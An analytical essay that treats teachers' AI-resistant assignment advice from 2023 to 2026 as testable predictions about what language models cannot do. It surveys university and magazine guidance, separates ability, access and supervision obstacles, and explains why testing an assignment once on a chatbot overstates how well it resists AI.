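# Teachers' AI-resistant assignments as a record of what language models fail at

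## How an assignment redesign makes a claim about language models

An AI-resistant assignment is schoolwork that a teacher designs so that a student who gives it to an AI system gets a poor result or no usable one. Teachers and universities have published advice on writing such assignments since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Much of this advice rests on beliefs about what AI systems cannot do. For example, telling students to write about last week's news helps only if AI systems handle last week's news badly. Such a belief is a predicted weakness, and anyone who knows when the advice appeared can go back and check it.

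### Models, prompts and tools

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text by estimating, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers train the model on an immense number of examples, and when it makes mistakes the training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections inside it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Nobody writes its rules by hand. The text a user submits is called the prompt. A student's prompt might be just an essay question, or it might also include the marking criteria and four pages of lecture notes.

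A model's training cutoff is the date its training data end. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the reference page for one recent model, gives a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September 2026, so the model was about two months behind the news at release. A model can still write fluently about events after its cutoff, but some of what it writes will be made up.

Students rarely use a language model on its own. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. The tools that matter most for schoolwork, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT capabilities overview*, are web search for recent information, image input for asking about a chart or screenshot, and file uploads for documents, spreadsheets and audio recordings. Basic versions of all three are free, with usage limits, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*.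 An administrator can switch off web search for a whole organisation, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, without changing the underlying model.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computing time and helps with harder problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until somebody grinds it and stays dry until somebody drowns it. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and gave a long justification. A reasoning model considered a pencil and a candle, rejected both, and answered "coffee bean".

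An agent is a model that takes actions over many steps, such as browsing, running code or filling in forms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also defines agents as acting with little or no human oversight. Since August 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT Work has been able to carry out tasks on some websites that require a login, once the user has signed in, according to the company's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*.

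### The claim inside a redesign

Caltech's *AI-Resistant Teaching*, a guide to altering existing assignments, contains a before-and-after pair from a software course. In the old version students explain the benefits of version control, the practice of keeping a record of every change to a program's code. In the new one each student picks a change from their own project, explains why it mattered, and supplies a link or screenshot of the record. The change protects the assignment only if an AI system will do worse on the second task than a student needs to. Written out, the claim has six blanks to fill:

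*Model M, with tools T and effort E, will score below mark P on task X at date D.*

Caltech's guide specifies a task but not which model is used, whether the student may upload the project's files, how many attempts the student makes, or what mark would count as failure. Most published advice omits the same four details. *AI-Resistant Teaching Strategies*, a website from which Caltech adapted part of its guide, defines the goal as making high marks much less likely for work that AI wrote alone. It doesn't give a number for "high marks", and "alone" only partly specifies the conditions under which the model is used. Imperial College London's *STEP 2*, which takes teachers through a trial of their own assessments, leaves the model to "your choice of AI software".

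A tip for making an assignment AI-resistant can be read in two ways if it doesn't specify the model, the tools or the amount of effort. The strict reading is that no model will do well, whatever the tools or effort, and a single good AI essay refutes it. The loose reading is that some chatbot will do badly if used carelessly, which is nearly always true and which hardly any result could refute. A teacher needs a claim between the two, about the models and tools that students actually have and the effort they will actually make.

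Of the details a claim of resistance can leave out, effort is the easiest to underrate. Suppose a chatbot's answer passes one time in five. A teacher who tries the question once has an 80% chance of seeing a fail, and may well conclude that the task is resistant. A student who asks the same model the same question five times has a chance of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of getting at least one answer that passes, if the attempts are independent. The student must also be able to tell which answer that is.

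Some guidance does specify M or E. For M, Otago Polytechnic's *Responding to generative AI for assessments in semester 2, 2023* tells course coordinators to test with the more powerful models, such as GPT-4. For E, the University of Queensland's *Teaching, learning, and assessment with Generative AI* tells teachers to regenerate the answer at least once, then add outlines and further prompts.

*A pragmatic protocol for stress testing assessment formats against GenAI*, by the academics Newton and Foltýnek, gives the most complete instructions. They ask the tester to report the tool, the model, its version and the date, to decide in advance how many attempts the tool gets, and to record every extra prompt. For P, they want the score compared with the pass mark and the spread of students' marks, since 70% is below average where students average 90% but above average where they average 50%. On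 effort, they lean the opposite way from Queensland. If cheating is the main worry, they think one attempt with the question pasted in word for word is perhaps the most valid test, though a tester might learn more from several. Using one attempt and using several are both defensible, and they can give opposite answers about the same assignment.

Researchers leave out the same terms. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited the literature that evaluates language models in applied fields, including education. Only 18.4% of the papers they examined in full text stated when the test took place. Of those on reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general from experiments on particular models.

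### Ability, access and supervision

An assignment can defeat a chatbot for different reasons. One is an ability obstacle, which means the model has everything it needs and still does the task badly. *Designing AI-Resilient Assessments Using Interconnected Problems* (2025) proposes such an obstacle for advanced data science courses, in which the teacher makes the parts of an assignment depend closely on each other. A student can still paste in all the parts, so the design relies on "intrinsic limitations" of language models. That is a strong claim, because an intrinsic limitation would hold at every D.

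An access obstacle arises when the model lacks information or a tool that the task needs, or cannot read the file type. In one assignment from *AI-Resistant Teaching Strategies*, students return to a recording of a workplace role-play from week 4, pick two moments where they helped or hurt clarity, and rewrite one confusing sentence. A model without the recording can only guess what anyone said. But ChatGPT can transcribe uploaded audio files, so the obstacle remains only while the student does not have the file or does not upload it.

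A supervision obstacle depends on where the student works. In *Outsmart ChatGPT*, an article for the magazine Education Week, the education journalist Alyson Klein (2023) collected eight tips from teachers and other specialists. One was to have students write essays by hand in class, which Klein suggested might be the surest method of all.

Many tips confuse access obstacles with claims about ability. Caltech's guide states that AI models have no direct access to students' experiences and cannot make meaning from them. The first half describes an access obstacle, which a student removes by typing three lines about a summer job. The second half is a claim about ability, and testing it means giving the model those three lines and marking the result. Access obstacles also give little protection to assignments on personal topics, because they work only where the marker can check the answer against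 the missing material. A teacher can play the week 4 recording, but nobody can look up a student's scariest moment. One of the teachers in Klein's article conceded that students "could make it up", and a chatbot could do the same.

The obstacles should last for different lengths of time, because different events remove them. Ability obstacles gradually disappear as models improve, but the order is hard to predict because the abilities of current systems are what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "jagged", meaning that they vary widely from task to task. According to *Evaluation in the Age of AI* (2026), many educators briefly thought that tasks set in realistic professional situations would be AI-proof, because they believed AI lacked tacit knowledge and lived experience. But the paper cites work by Kofinas and colleagues, who found that language models simulate such situations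 very well.

Access obstacles are likely to disappear more abruptly, as soon as a company adds a tool or a student finds the right file. Even a mediocre model may come close enough to the answer once it has the recording, but making a model more capable doesn't help if it still lacks the recording. Access obstacles can also return, such as when a school blocks web search.

Supervision depends on rooms, staff and rules, so progress in AI mostly doesn't affect it. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, makes a related distinction between "friction" and "assurance". Friction makes an AI answer worse or more laborious to produce, and it weakens as tools improve. Assurance, such as supervised work and oral examination, lasts longer, though he expects people to find ways to defeat it too. His friction category includes limits on both what a model is able to do and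 what it can access. That may be enough for judging whether a redesign still protects a course, but it is too coarse for learning what models can do, because an access limit may disappear only because someone added a search feature.

### One tip worked through

Klein's third tip was to have students write about a very recent news event. Joshua Rosenberg, who teaches STEM education at the University of Tennessee, suggested having them compare the balloon the Chinese government had reportedly just sent to spy on the United States with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He reasoned that ChatGPT could not capture much about events only days old. He expected a "muddled" answer, possibly with factual errors that would alert the teacher.

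The article supplies X, the essay, and D, 14 February 2023. For M it gives ChatGPT, without a version. The rest takes some interpretation. The most natural T is none, with neither web search nor articles in the prompt, and the most natural E is one attempt with the question as the teacher wrote it. P could be the ordinary pass mark for the course. The claim then runs: *the ChatGPT of mid-February 2023, given only the question, once, will fail an essay comparing the balloon with the Cuban missile crisis.*

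Rosenberg's explanation is that the model lacks access to information, which doesn't imply that it compares events badly. Only half of the information is missing, because many texts of the kind developers use to train models cover the crisis of 1962. A generous marker might narrowly pass an essay that is sound on Kennedy and vague on the balloon, so P cannot be left blank.

A fair test would have the same model write three sets of, say, ten essays, with a fresh chat for each essay. For the first set, the model gets only the balloon question. For the second, it also gets two newspaper reports. The third set is a control that compares the missile crisis with an old event of a similar kind, such as the Soviet shooting-down of an American U-2 spy plane in 1960. Markers then grade all the essays, mixed in with real student essays, without knowing which are which.

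The result confirms the claim if at least eight of the ten question-only balloon essays fail and at least eight of the U-2 essays pass. It refutes the claim if five or more of the question-only balloon essays pass. Any other result means more essays are needed. For the second set, the model is given the reports. If those essays pass, the model failed earlier because it lacked access to the reports. If they still fail, the model also has some difficulty with the task itself.

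The tester has to use judgement to set those cut-offs, but should do so before anyone sees a mark. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge in AI models, has a rule that also suits assignments. A report should state which scores would show that an ability is present or absent, and whether the evaluators set those ranges before or after the test.

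In Klein's article, Peter Gault, who runs the literacy organisation Quill, also warned of the tip's main weakness, which is that ChatGPT will use sources if a user points it to them. He suggested trying an assignment in ChatGPT with a link included. Pasting in the full text is a more reliable test because it works whether or not the chatbot can open links.

Anyone who repeats the test later has to change the question, because "very recent" has to mean "after the model's training cutoff". GPT-4, which OpenAI released a month after Klein's article, had a cutoff of September 2021 and so had the same gap in its knowledge. For Claude Fable 5.1 the event would have to fall after June 2026, so the balloon question would test that model's recall of history.

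### Five verdicts

A test of this kind can lead to one of five verdicts on the prediction. The last column of the table shows each verdict applied to the news tip.

| Verdict | What the tests show | For the news tip |
|---|---|---|
| False when first tested | A model already available when the advice appeared reaches mark P | The ChatGPT of February 2023 passes from the question alone |
| Overtaken by a better model | The early model fails; a later one passes with the same tools and effort | A later model passes without search, on an event after its own cutoff |
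| Overtaken by an added tool | The model fails without the tool and passes with it | Essays fail without web search and pass with it |
| Weaker but still measurable | Current models pass, but lose marks that they do not lose on a comparable task | Essays with search pass, but score below those on the old event |
| Still standing | Current models stay below P with ordinary tools and reasonable effort | Essays with search still fail |

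A predicted weakness has held up if either of the last two applies. "Ordinary tools" means roughly what a student can get for free, and "reasonable effort" allows a sensible prompt and a few attempts.

The second and third verdicts are hard to tell apart when a company releases a new model and a new tool together. Running the new model with the tool off and, where possible, the old model with the tool on can help separate them. The second run may not stay possible for long, because companies withdraw old models. Anthropic, for example, may retire Claude Fable 5.1 as early as September 2027. The second verdict would also be odd for the news tip, because even an improved model has no information about events after its cutoff unless it can search. A pass without search would suggest that the model had become better at writing around the missing facts, or that the marker had not checked the facts.

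Supervision obstacles receive none of these verdicts, because they give no evidence about a model's ability. Having students handwrite an essay in class keeps ChatGPT out whether it would have scored 5% or 100%. Ansari observes that AI can write a student's essay but cannot sit the viva, the oral examination that follows it. This is because the student has to attend in person, so it doesn't show whether a model could answer the examiner's questions. Testing that would require giving a model the questions and marking its replies.

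## What published guidance said models could not do, 2023 to 2026

Guides to AI-resistant assignments are hard to use as historical evidence. Most are web pages that universities and companies edit without notice, and many are undated. Old and new claims can appear on the same page. A magazine article is easier to use because its date normally applies to the whole text, so the eight tips Klein compiled for Education Week are a good place to start.

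### Education Week's eight tips, February 2023

Only four of the eight tips depend on ChatGPT being bad at something, although the headline described assignments that ChatGPT "can't do". Those four concern recent news, personal writing, local issues and large projects.

For personal writing, Klein suggested asking students about their scariest moment, or whether they would rather be the bucket or the sand. Rosenberg, who also proposed the spy-balloon essay, told her that AI had difficulty faking highly personal writing "at this point". Kristin Daley Conti, a science teacher in Massachusetts, trusted the tip because her 7th graders like talking about themselves too much to give the job to a chatbot. Her reason is about her students, so no improvement in AI would refute it. Michelle Brown, who runs the reading programme CommonLit, worried that even if the tip worked, students who write mainly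 about themselves would get less practice at drawing complex texts together.

The local tip covered topics such as a new school rule, the student council election, or a nearby pond whose water the class had studied. Rosenberg guessed that there was little online about such a small pond. The experts Klein consulted expected ChatGPT to get better at local matters as it became more sophisticated. Students could already get around the tip, though, because Gault's warning about links also applied to articles in the local newspaper.

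Joseph South, of the International Society for Technology in Education, made the most confident prediction. Several school districts had run projects in which pupils tested their local water, charted the effect of local policies on it, and presented the results. "It'd be impossible to cheat on that project with it," he said of ChatGPT. He was right that ChatGPT couldn't collect the samples, but it could have compared the water policies of different states or written up the charts, and a pupil could have invented the readings.

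The other four tips don't depend on a weakness in the model. Rosenberg wanted students to explain how they chose their topic and structure because this would make them more accountable. He didn't suggest that ChatGPT couldn't invent such an explanation. Daley Conti liked recorded presentations because even a student who had used ChatGPT would have to read and digest the text before talking about it. Handwriting in class relies on supervision. The last tip, to run the assignment through ChatGPT first, is a way to test the others.

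### University guidance in 2023 and 2024

Universities were soon giving similar advice. The University of Nicosia's *Reimagining Assignments In The ChatGPT Era*, from 17 May 2023, recommends questions that combine course content, class conversations and the student's experience, on the grounds that AI tools are worse at connecting these. One reworked business question asks which motivation theories from class, or from lecture notes 5 to 10, would suit a workplace the student knows. Students also had to include their LinkedIn profile, presumably so the marker could check that the workplace existed. Nicosia's staff accepted that students might still use ChatGPT, but expected they would have to read and rework the output carefully.

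Dominican University of California's *Productively Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom* is undated, but it mentions what OpenAI was doing "as of April" and describes GPT-4 as "emerging", so most of the text probably comes from spring 2023. The page still advises putting images in questions because ChatGPT accepts only text. It adds that ChatGPT could already begin to interpret images, although the public did not yet have this function.

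They were also more sceptical of personal writing than Rosenberg had been a few months earlier. They noted that AI was already producing passable "personal" essays for college applications, but thought a personal element might still put students off cheating, especially if the teacher knew them well. Their case for class-specific assignments rested on effort, because a model wouldn't have the details of weeks of group work and a student would need a long time to type them all in. They also reported something close to a test, which is unusual in this literature. They had seen ChatGPT handle some assignments well until the question asked for evidence from a video shown in class. They didn't report how many assignments they tried or what marks the answers would have got.

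Karen Kenny, an academic developer at the University of Exeter, asked ChatGPT for a crochet pattern for a chihuahua and followed it. The result was a brown ball with two ears and a small tail. In *An evaluation of ChatGPT in action*, an article for Times Higher Education, she marked ChatGPT's answer against sample university criteria. She gave it a fail for knowledge, a third-class pass for analysis, a fail for use of literature and an upper second for employment skills, and thought it could pass overall. She blamed the criteria, which rewarded clear instructions even if the result didn't look like a dog. The article is undated, but in *Loki's tail*, a later piece for the Bristol Institute for Learning and Teaching, Kenny dates the experiment to early 2023.

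Her tips include predictions that Klein's do not. She advised teachers to refer to a particular lecture slide, or to page 350 of the core text, because AI could not get behind firewalls. She suggested asking for a slide deck, a poster or an infographic, formats she believed it could not produce. She also suggested having students defend a morally bad action, because AI was "relentlessly positive, and politically correct". This last obstacle depends partly on what a company trains its model to decline, so the company could remove it without making the model more capable.

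By autumn 2023 such advice was common. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (McDonald, Johri and colleagues, 2024) examined what 116 research-intensive US universities had put online by late November 2023. Of these, 63 (54%) offered guidance on designing assignments that discourage AI use and 73 (63%) encouraged AI use, so at least 20 did both. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) found that none of 104 highly ranked US universities had banned the tools outright and that 57 left the rules to instructors. This second paper is an example of the dating problem, since it first appeared in December 2023 but now covers documents up to April 2024.

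Guidance published in autumn 2024 had changed less than the models had. Teaching Channel's *Outsmarting the Bots* (2024), from a company that sells courses to teachers, recommends comic strips, songs and open-ended projects because AI "often lacks the spark of original thought". *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Creatively in the Classroom and Research* (2024) recommends current real-world examples, and questions that require both interpreting an image and pulling content together. Paying ChatGPT users had by then been able to upload images for about a year.

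University of Glasgow's *Things to consider* (2024) advises teachers to test the application of knowledge instead of recall. The university also notes that closed-book, in-person exams make AI use "impossible", but recommends them in only a very small number of cases. It therefore preferred a method that relied on a prediction about AI's weaknesses over one that did not. It may have had good reasons, such as the cost of exam halls or the value of longer work.

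### From "ChatGPT cannot" to "nothing is AI-proof"

The Open University's *Generative AI and Assessment toolkit v2* (spring 2026) states in its introduction that there is no such thing as an "AI-proof" assessment. The first version, from 2024, had recommended five strategies: module-specific content, reflection, critical thinking, human skills and authentic assessment, meaning tasks that resemble real work. The new version describes these as "no longer sufficient" because AI has advanced. Few guides state so plainly that earlier advice has become outdated.

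However, all five strategies remain in the toolkit. The university added two more, assessing the process as well as the product and assessing how well students evaluate AI output. It also kept many predicted weaknesses. It expects AI to do less well with specific module materials, recent examples and weighing up the sides of a debate, and to struggle with moral judgements. The toolkit doesn't mention testing any of this. The disclaimer on the first page therefore has little effect on the advice that follows.

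University of Michigan-Flint's undated page *Redesigning Assignments* calls "AI-proof" a misleading goal, since an assignment that resists AI today might be vulnerable tomorrow. It still encourages teachers to have students connect their work to their own lives, current events and earlier parts of the course, on the grounds that this makes learning more meaningful. Other guides had recommended largely the same tasks for defeating ChatGPT.

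Colorado State University's *How do I AI Proof My Assignments?* says that no assignment is AI-proof. It adds that approaches from a year earlier had already lost some of their relevance and that its own examples "may be irrelevant in a short time". The examples come from notes on a workshop by James Lang of Notre Dame. In one, students choose the classmate's comment that they found most thought-provoking that week. The hope is that using AI for this would seem silly, although the page acknowledges that some students might do it anyway. This is a prediction about what students will feel like doing, so testing a model could not settle it. A post of tips for fall 2025 on the same site suggests roughly when this page appeared but doesn't establish the date.

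Many writers were already hedging their advice on AI-proof assignments in 2023, so the doubts in 2026 guidance were not new. Kenny thought her tips "may help in the short term". Danny Liu and Adam Bridgeman asked what to do "if we can't out-design or out-run AI" in the title of a University of Sydney article from 12 July 2023, which Ansari cites in a November 2026 review of the field. The warning does seem to have become more prominent, since Kenny put it in her last sentence and the Open University put it on the first page.

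The vocabulary changed as well. Ireland's Higher Education Authority preferred the term "AI-resilient" in its guidance, *Generative AI in Higher Education Teaching & Learning* (O'Sullivan, Lowry and colleagues, 2025). The document has a month, a version number and a permanent identifier, so it will be much easier to check than most. Times Higher Education, which had run Kenny's tips for defeating ChatGPT, published *The difference between AI-proof and AI-authentic engineering education* (Shahid, 2026), on how to keep classroom learning valuable when engineering students turn to AI first.

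Other teachers stopped looking for tasks that models do badly and changed the conditions students work under. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School complained that students were putting business cases through ChatGPT and arriving with "accurate but superficial" knowledge, according to *How to teach in era of AI, grade inflation* (Lamb, 2026). She now suggests handing out a one- or two-page case in class, with no technology allowed, and assigning the reading for afterwards.

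### The predictions that continued

Some writers in 2026 still named things AI does badly. Macmillan Learning's *Assessment in the Age of AI*, last updated on 27 January 2026, claims that generative AI struggles with specific detail and imperfect real-world data. It recommends asking students why their own lab results fell 15% short of the expected yield, given an equipment fault mentioned in class. However, a student can tell the model about the fault in one line, and Macmillan reports no test of whether the model could then explain the shortfall. The article also recommends Macmillan's own teaching platform.

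The most carefully stated prediction comes from a student, Isayan (2026), whose Harvard Crimson opinion piece of 13 October, *Don't Kill the Take-Home Paper*, argues that chatbots usually fail when a social science paper has to make an original argument. He says that their thesis at first only restates the literature, and that when asked for something more complicated, they make a claim unconnected to what scholars are discussing. His example is the final paper of his first-year writing course on personhood in US constitutional law. Students researched an issue from one of the Supreme Court decisions they had covered, then formed a hypothesis about its role outside the context of the class. Isayan doubts that AI could do both at "A-quality".

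Isayan's claim specifies a task, a date and a mark, which is more than most guides do. He leaves out the model and the amount of effort, and his evidence is his own experience. The mark is also high. Kenny wanted questions that AI "cannot pass", whereas Isayan's claim would still hold if AI earned a B-minus, and he imagines a cheating student receiving one. He also concedes that short reflections and summaries "must go", though reflection was one of the Open University's five strategies.

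Hernandez (2026) makes the broadest claim in *I Used AI to Build AI-Resistant Assignments*, promising "uncheatable" assessments through originality, personal connection and purpose. He is a teacher who built a free app that rates how easily students could cheat on an assignment. But he also writes that a determined student will manage to cheat, however good the design. His argument makes more sense as one about motivation, since students who care about their work have less reason to hand it to AI.

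The *Faculty Checklist to Determine if Content is "AI-Proof"*, from the American Association of Colleges of Osteopathic Medicine (AACOM), states that AI tools "currently struggle" to combine complex viewpoints or apply concepts to new scenarios with real rigour. The checklist is undated, so "currently" could mean almost any time since 2022. Dominican's staff had already written, probably in spring 2023, that ChatGPT did a pretty good job of analysis and synthesis.

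The table lists the main predictions in roughly chronological order. "Ability" and "access" describe the obstacle that the stated reason implies, which may not be the real obstacle.

| Predicted weakness | Source and date | Stated reason | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal writing | Klein, 14 February 2023 | AI has difficulty faking highly personal writing | Ability |
| Local issues | Klein, 14 February 2023 | Little information online | Access |
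| Very recent news | Klein, 14 February 2023 | No information about the last few days | Access |
| Fieldwork projects | Klein, 14 February 2023 | An AI essay cannot stand in for the project | Access |
| Slide decks, posters, infographics | Kenny in Times Higher Education, undated, probably 2023 | AI cannot produce the format | Access |
| Defending a bad action | Kenny in Times Higher Education, undated, probably 2023 | AI is always positive | Ability, as trained |
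| Questions about images | Dominican University of California, undated, probably spring 2023 | ChatGPT accepts only text | Access |
| Cases built up in class | Dominican University of California, undated, probably spring 2023 | AI lacks the details, and supplying them takes time | Access |
| Linking course, class talk and experience | University of Nicosia, 17 May 2023 | AI connects these sources less well | Ability |
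| Original creative work | Teaching Channel, 27 September 2024 | AI often lacks original thought | Ability |
| Odd laboratory results | Macmillan Learning, updated 27 January 2026 | AI struggles with specific detail and imperfect data | Mostly ability |
| Weighing debates, moral judgement | The Open University, spring 2026 | AI struggles with judgement in context and has no lived experience | Ability |
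| Original argument based on the literature | Isayan, 13 October 2026 | AI restates existing work or loses touch with it | Ability |
| Synthesis and new scenarios | AACOM, undated | AI lacks analytical rigour | Ability |

Six of the nine predictions from 2023 are about what models could access, such as a class slide, and the later ones are mainly about what models could do. These predictions are a selection, so the counts are only weak evidence, but one would expect this change once chatbots could search the web and read slides and other files that students uploaded.

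The recommended tasks hardly changed. The University of Central Arkansas's *Process over Product* (August 2025) still lists class discussions, current events, local or campus issues and personal experience. The advice to use course material is the clearest case where the recommendation stayed the same but the reason changed. Kenny recommended it in 2023 because AI could not access it, and the Open University recommends it in 2026 because AI engages with it less deeply. The Open University's claim may be true, but it needs separate evidence.

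### Ansari's count of design sources

Ansari has made the best attempt to count such claims. He coded 41 research and sector sources and 55 policy documents, and judged that 27 of the 41 sources bore on how to design assessments. For those 27, he recorded whether AI handles the work they discuss well. One discussed work at which AI is weaker, four discussed work at which it is strong, 14 were mixed, and the question did not apply to the other eight. He concludes that almost none of these sources argue that any type of task is robustly beyond AI.

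The only one of the 27 sources that places its task where AI is weaker is a 1996 paper by John Biggs on matching teaching and assessment to the intended outcomes. It is one of nine sources older than ChatGPT, so it could not have been a prediction about ChatGPT. Of the remaining 18, none places its task where AI is weaker, four place it where AI is strong, 13 are mixed, and one has no code. The finding is therefore slightly stronger than the headline figure suggests.

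The "mixed" category is broad, though. A guide could say that nothing is AI-proof, list half a dozen weaknesses, and still count as mixed, as the Open University's toolkit probably would. The count is therefore good evidence that few academic authors base a design on a weakness they expect to be permanent, but much weaker evidence that they have stopped predicting weaknesses. Ansari himself writes that AI is less good at work based on a student's own data, context and live reasoning, though he considers the gap small and closing for ordinary coursework.

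Ansari also disagrees with Chahna Gonsalves, who argued in 2025 that assignments tied to a practical and personal context hold up better because AI struggles with complexity and personal interpretation. He objects that her evidence about AI dates from 2023. The disagreement is partly about timing, since such tasks may have resisted earlier models but not current ones.

Ansari acknowledges limits to his method. A language model proposed the codes, and only he checked them. Nobody has yet recoded the sources independently. He chose the documents for variety and did not try to make the sample representative. Of the 55 policy documents, 26 are from the UK, including nine from King's College London. He excluded sources that deal only with schools, which rules out articles like Klein's. He also reports the AI-strength codes only for the literature. As a sign of caution in the policy documents,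 he reports instead that 32 of the 55 carry some notice that they are interim, under review or likely to change.

### How the advice gets copied and kept

A count of guides can easily overstate how many people have independently noticed a weakness. If ten guides recommend local topics, for example, they may all be repeating one teacher's guess rather than reporting separate experiences. Caltech's handout *AI Resistant Assignments* credits one of its strategies to a University of Chicago page and to Ashley Evans's website, *AI-Resistant Teaching Strategies*. The link to her site includes a tracking code from a teaching newsletter of 5 June 2025, so somebody at Caltech probably found the site through an email, and this part of the handout can't be older than that date. Grand Valley State University reproduces *Designing AI Resistant Assignments in Higher Education* (2026) by Hypothesis, a company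 that sells annotation software. The University of Illinois Springfield refers readers to guides from Harvard, Vanderbilt and Northern Illinois, and the education company Risepoint lists Northern Illinois and Teaching Channel among its references.

Copying a tip would matter less if someone had tested it. Dominican's remark about class videos and Kenny's crocheted dog are about as close as these guides come, and neither is much of a test. In Edutopia's *Is Your Assignment Vulnerable to AI?* (July 2026), teachers sort tasks from highly vulnerable to more resilient by discussing them, without giving any to a chatbot. The article ranks interviewing experts as safer than analysing climate data that the teacher supplies.

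Jackson State University's *Prompt Template Using AI to Design Assignments* (2026) has teachers use a chatbot as an adviser. They ask it how a student would use AI to cheat on the assignment, then have it close the loophole. The model's prediction of what models can do might be good, but having it attempt the assignment would take about as long and would give the teacher an answer to mark.

Some guidance, such as asking only for "critical thinking", is too general to test as a prediction of what models cannot do. *Designing AI-Aware Assessment in Higher Education* (2026), an analysis of 21 guidance documents from four regions, found that institutions differ in how clearly they turn broad principles into assessment practice.

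Failed tips are the hardest part of the record to recover. A teacher who tries one and finds that ChatGPT still gets a B has little reason to publish the result, and a university that deletes a tip usually leaves no note. The surviving predictions therefore look better than the full set would. Neglected pages make teachers' predictions look worse, because readers may mistake old advice for current advice. Anyone who did so with Dominican's page would think that teachers still believed ChatGPT could not read an image.

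Teachers can also have a good reason to keep using a tip after its prediction about models has failed. Lang emphasised to his workshop that the assignments were for learning, not necessarily for preventing cheating. Testing the local pond and comparing the results with global trends is a good science lesson even if a chatbot could write the report.

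## Teachers' own trials and contests

Teachers usually test an assignment in a few minutes by pasting the instructions into a chatbot, reading the answer and deciding what mark it would get. If the answer is good, they rewrite the task and try again until the chatbot does badly, then give students that version. Imperial College London gives staff a checklist for judging whether the answer is coherent, follows the instructions and has accurate references, and how likely it would be to get a good grade.

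A teacher's own trial of an assignment is better than no test, but it usually consists of one attempt, often with a free model, while some students pay for a better one. The teacher also tends to stop at the first answer, although a student who gets a vague paragraph can ask for a more specific one. All this makes an assignment look more resistant than it is. The teacher marking the answer also wrote the task, knows that a machine answered it, and may hope that the machine fails. That could bias the result either way, since a nervous teacher might be too impressed by fluent prose.

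For the University of Oregon's *AI Health Check*, three undergraduates and a staff member tested assignments and scored them out of 25 for vulnerability to AI misuse. They wrote 24 reports for 17 faculty members in spring 2025. Outside testers have less reason to hope for a particular result than teachers testing their own assignments. But the score combines ratings on five criteria, so it is hard to compare with a pass mark.

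Automating the trial doesn't necessarily improve it. In *The Impact of Language Models on Academic Evaluation*, Bonacorsi (2026) used an automated procedure to turn 50 simple multiple-choice questions about machine learning into "AI-resistant" versions. He tested them only on GPT-4, which was about three years old by then, with ten rewordings of each question. His index of resistance combines the fall in the model's stated confidence with two measures of how its answers vary. The average was 0.128, just above his threshold of 0.12. But the index doesn't measure whether the answers were right. On an average question, the model chose the same option about eight times in ten, so if that option was correct, a student who pasted in the question would usually get the mark.

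### Question testing on a database module

*Assessment Design in the GenAI Era* (Islam and Roelleke, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a teaching team tested its questions. The team ran a second-year database module with about 270 students at a UK university. In some coursework and exam questions, students had to copy an answer from AI or the web (X1), write their own answer (X2), and judge the copied answer (X3). The team therefore wanted questions on which a pasted answer would leave the student something to correct, rather than questions that kept AI out.

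The team drafted each question, tried it in tools that students were likely to use, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, and checked the answers for errors and omissions. If a generic prompt produced an almost complete answer, they revised the question and tested it again. Most revisions added a short scenario, an invented database layout, or a small detail that changed the right answer. Others were slight, such as the change from "List and explain the data warehouse schemas" to "list and classify the main data warehouse schemas". It isn't obvious why a chatbot that could answer the first would struggle with the second, and Islam and Roelleke report no marks for the AI answers to either version.

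Their observations about the tools are more specific than most guidance. In SQL, the language for querying databases, the tools often joined the tables correctly but sometimes counted the wrong thing. In design questions, the tools might put a source, its owner and its provider into one type of record when separate types would have been better.

Retesting the revised question improves on the usual trial, but other faults remain. The team deliberately used the prompts that students would probably try first, so the trials don't show how well the questions would resist a persistent student. Team members judged the answers themselves. The stored AI answers are only examples, and the paper doesn't give the model versions or the number of attempts per question, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. Islam and Roelleke claim only that the questions became less susceptible to superficial use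 of AI, and they warn that the tests need repeating as tools change.

The students averaged 11.5 out of 18 on the SQL questions and 6.55 on the design questions, but these low marks are weak evidence that the AI tools did badly. Students earned marks for documenting, revising and judging the AI answer, and some left parts blank. Even in the practice exam that followed this coursework, only 22 of the 50 attempted answers had substantial text in all three parts.

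### Why one failed attempt misleads

A language model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, which matters to a teacher who keeps the questions that a model fails.

Suppose a teacher has 100 questions. The model has an 80% chance of answering each of the first 50 correctly, and a 20% chance for each of the other 50. The teacher tries every question once and keeps the ones the model gets wrong, which on average will be 10 of the easier questions and 40 of the harder ones. These 50 questions look resistant because the model has failed all of them. Then a student puts them into the same model. It gets 8 of the 10 easier questions and 8 of the 40 harder ones right, for a total of 16, or 32%.

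The general formula needs only the chance *p* that the model answers a given question correctly. The teacher keeps the question with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the probability that the teacher keeps it and the model then gets it right is *p*(1 − *p*). Over a large set of questions, the success rate on the second try is therefore:

*Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p)*

In the example, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16 for every question, because 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.2 × 0.8 are the same. The top of the fraction is 100 × 0.16 = 16 and the bottom is 50 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.8 = 50.

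Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The teacher selected some questions that the model had failed by chance, so it can do better on them later without having improved. A student who made five attempts at each of the 50 questions would get at least one right answer to about 74% of them. Testing twice helps somewhat. If the teacher keeps only the questions that the model fails both times, about 34 remain, and the success rate on the next try is 24%. More tests would bring it closer to 20%, the model's true rate on the harder questions.

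Rewriting a task until the chatbot fails adds to the problem. Even if the rewriting doesn't make the task any harder, a model that passes each version 80% of the time will probably fail at least one of five versions.

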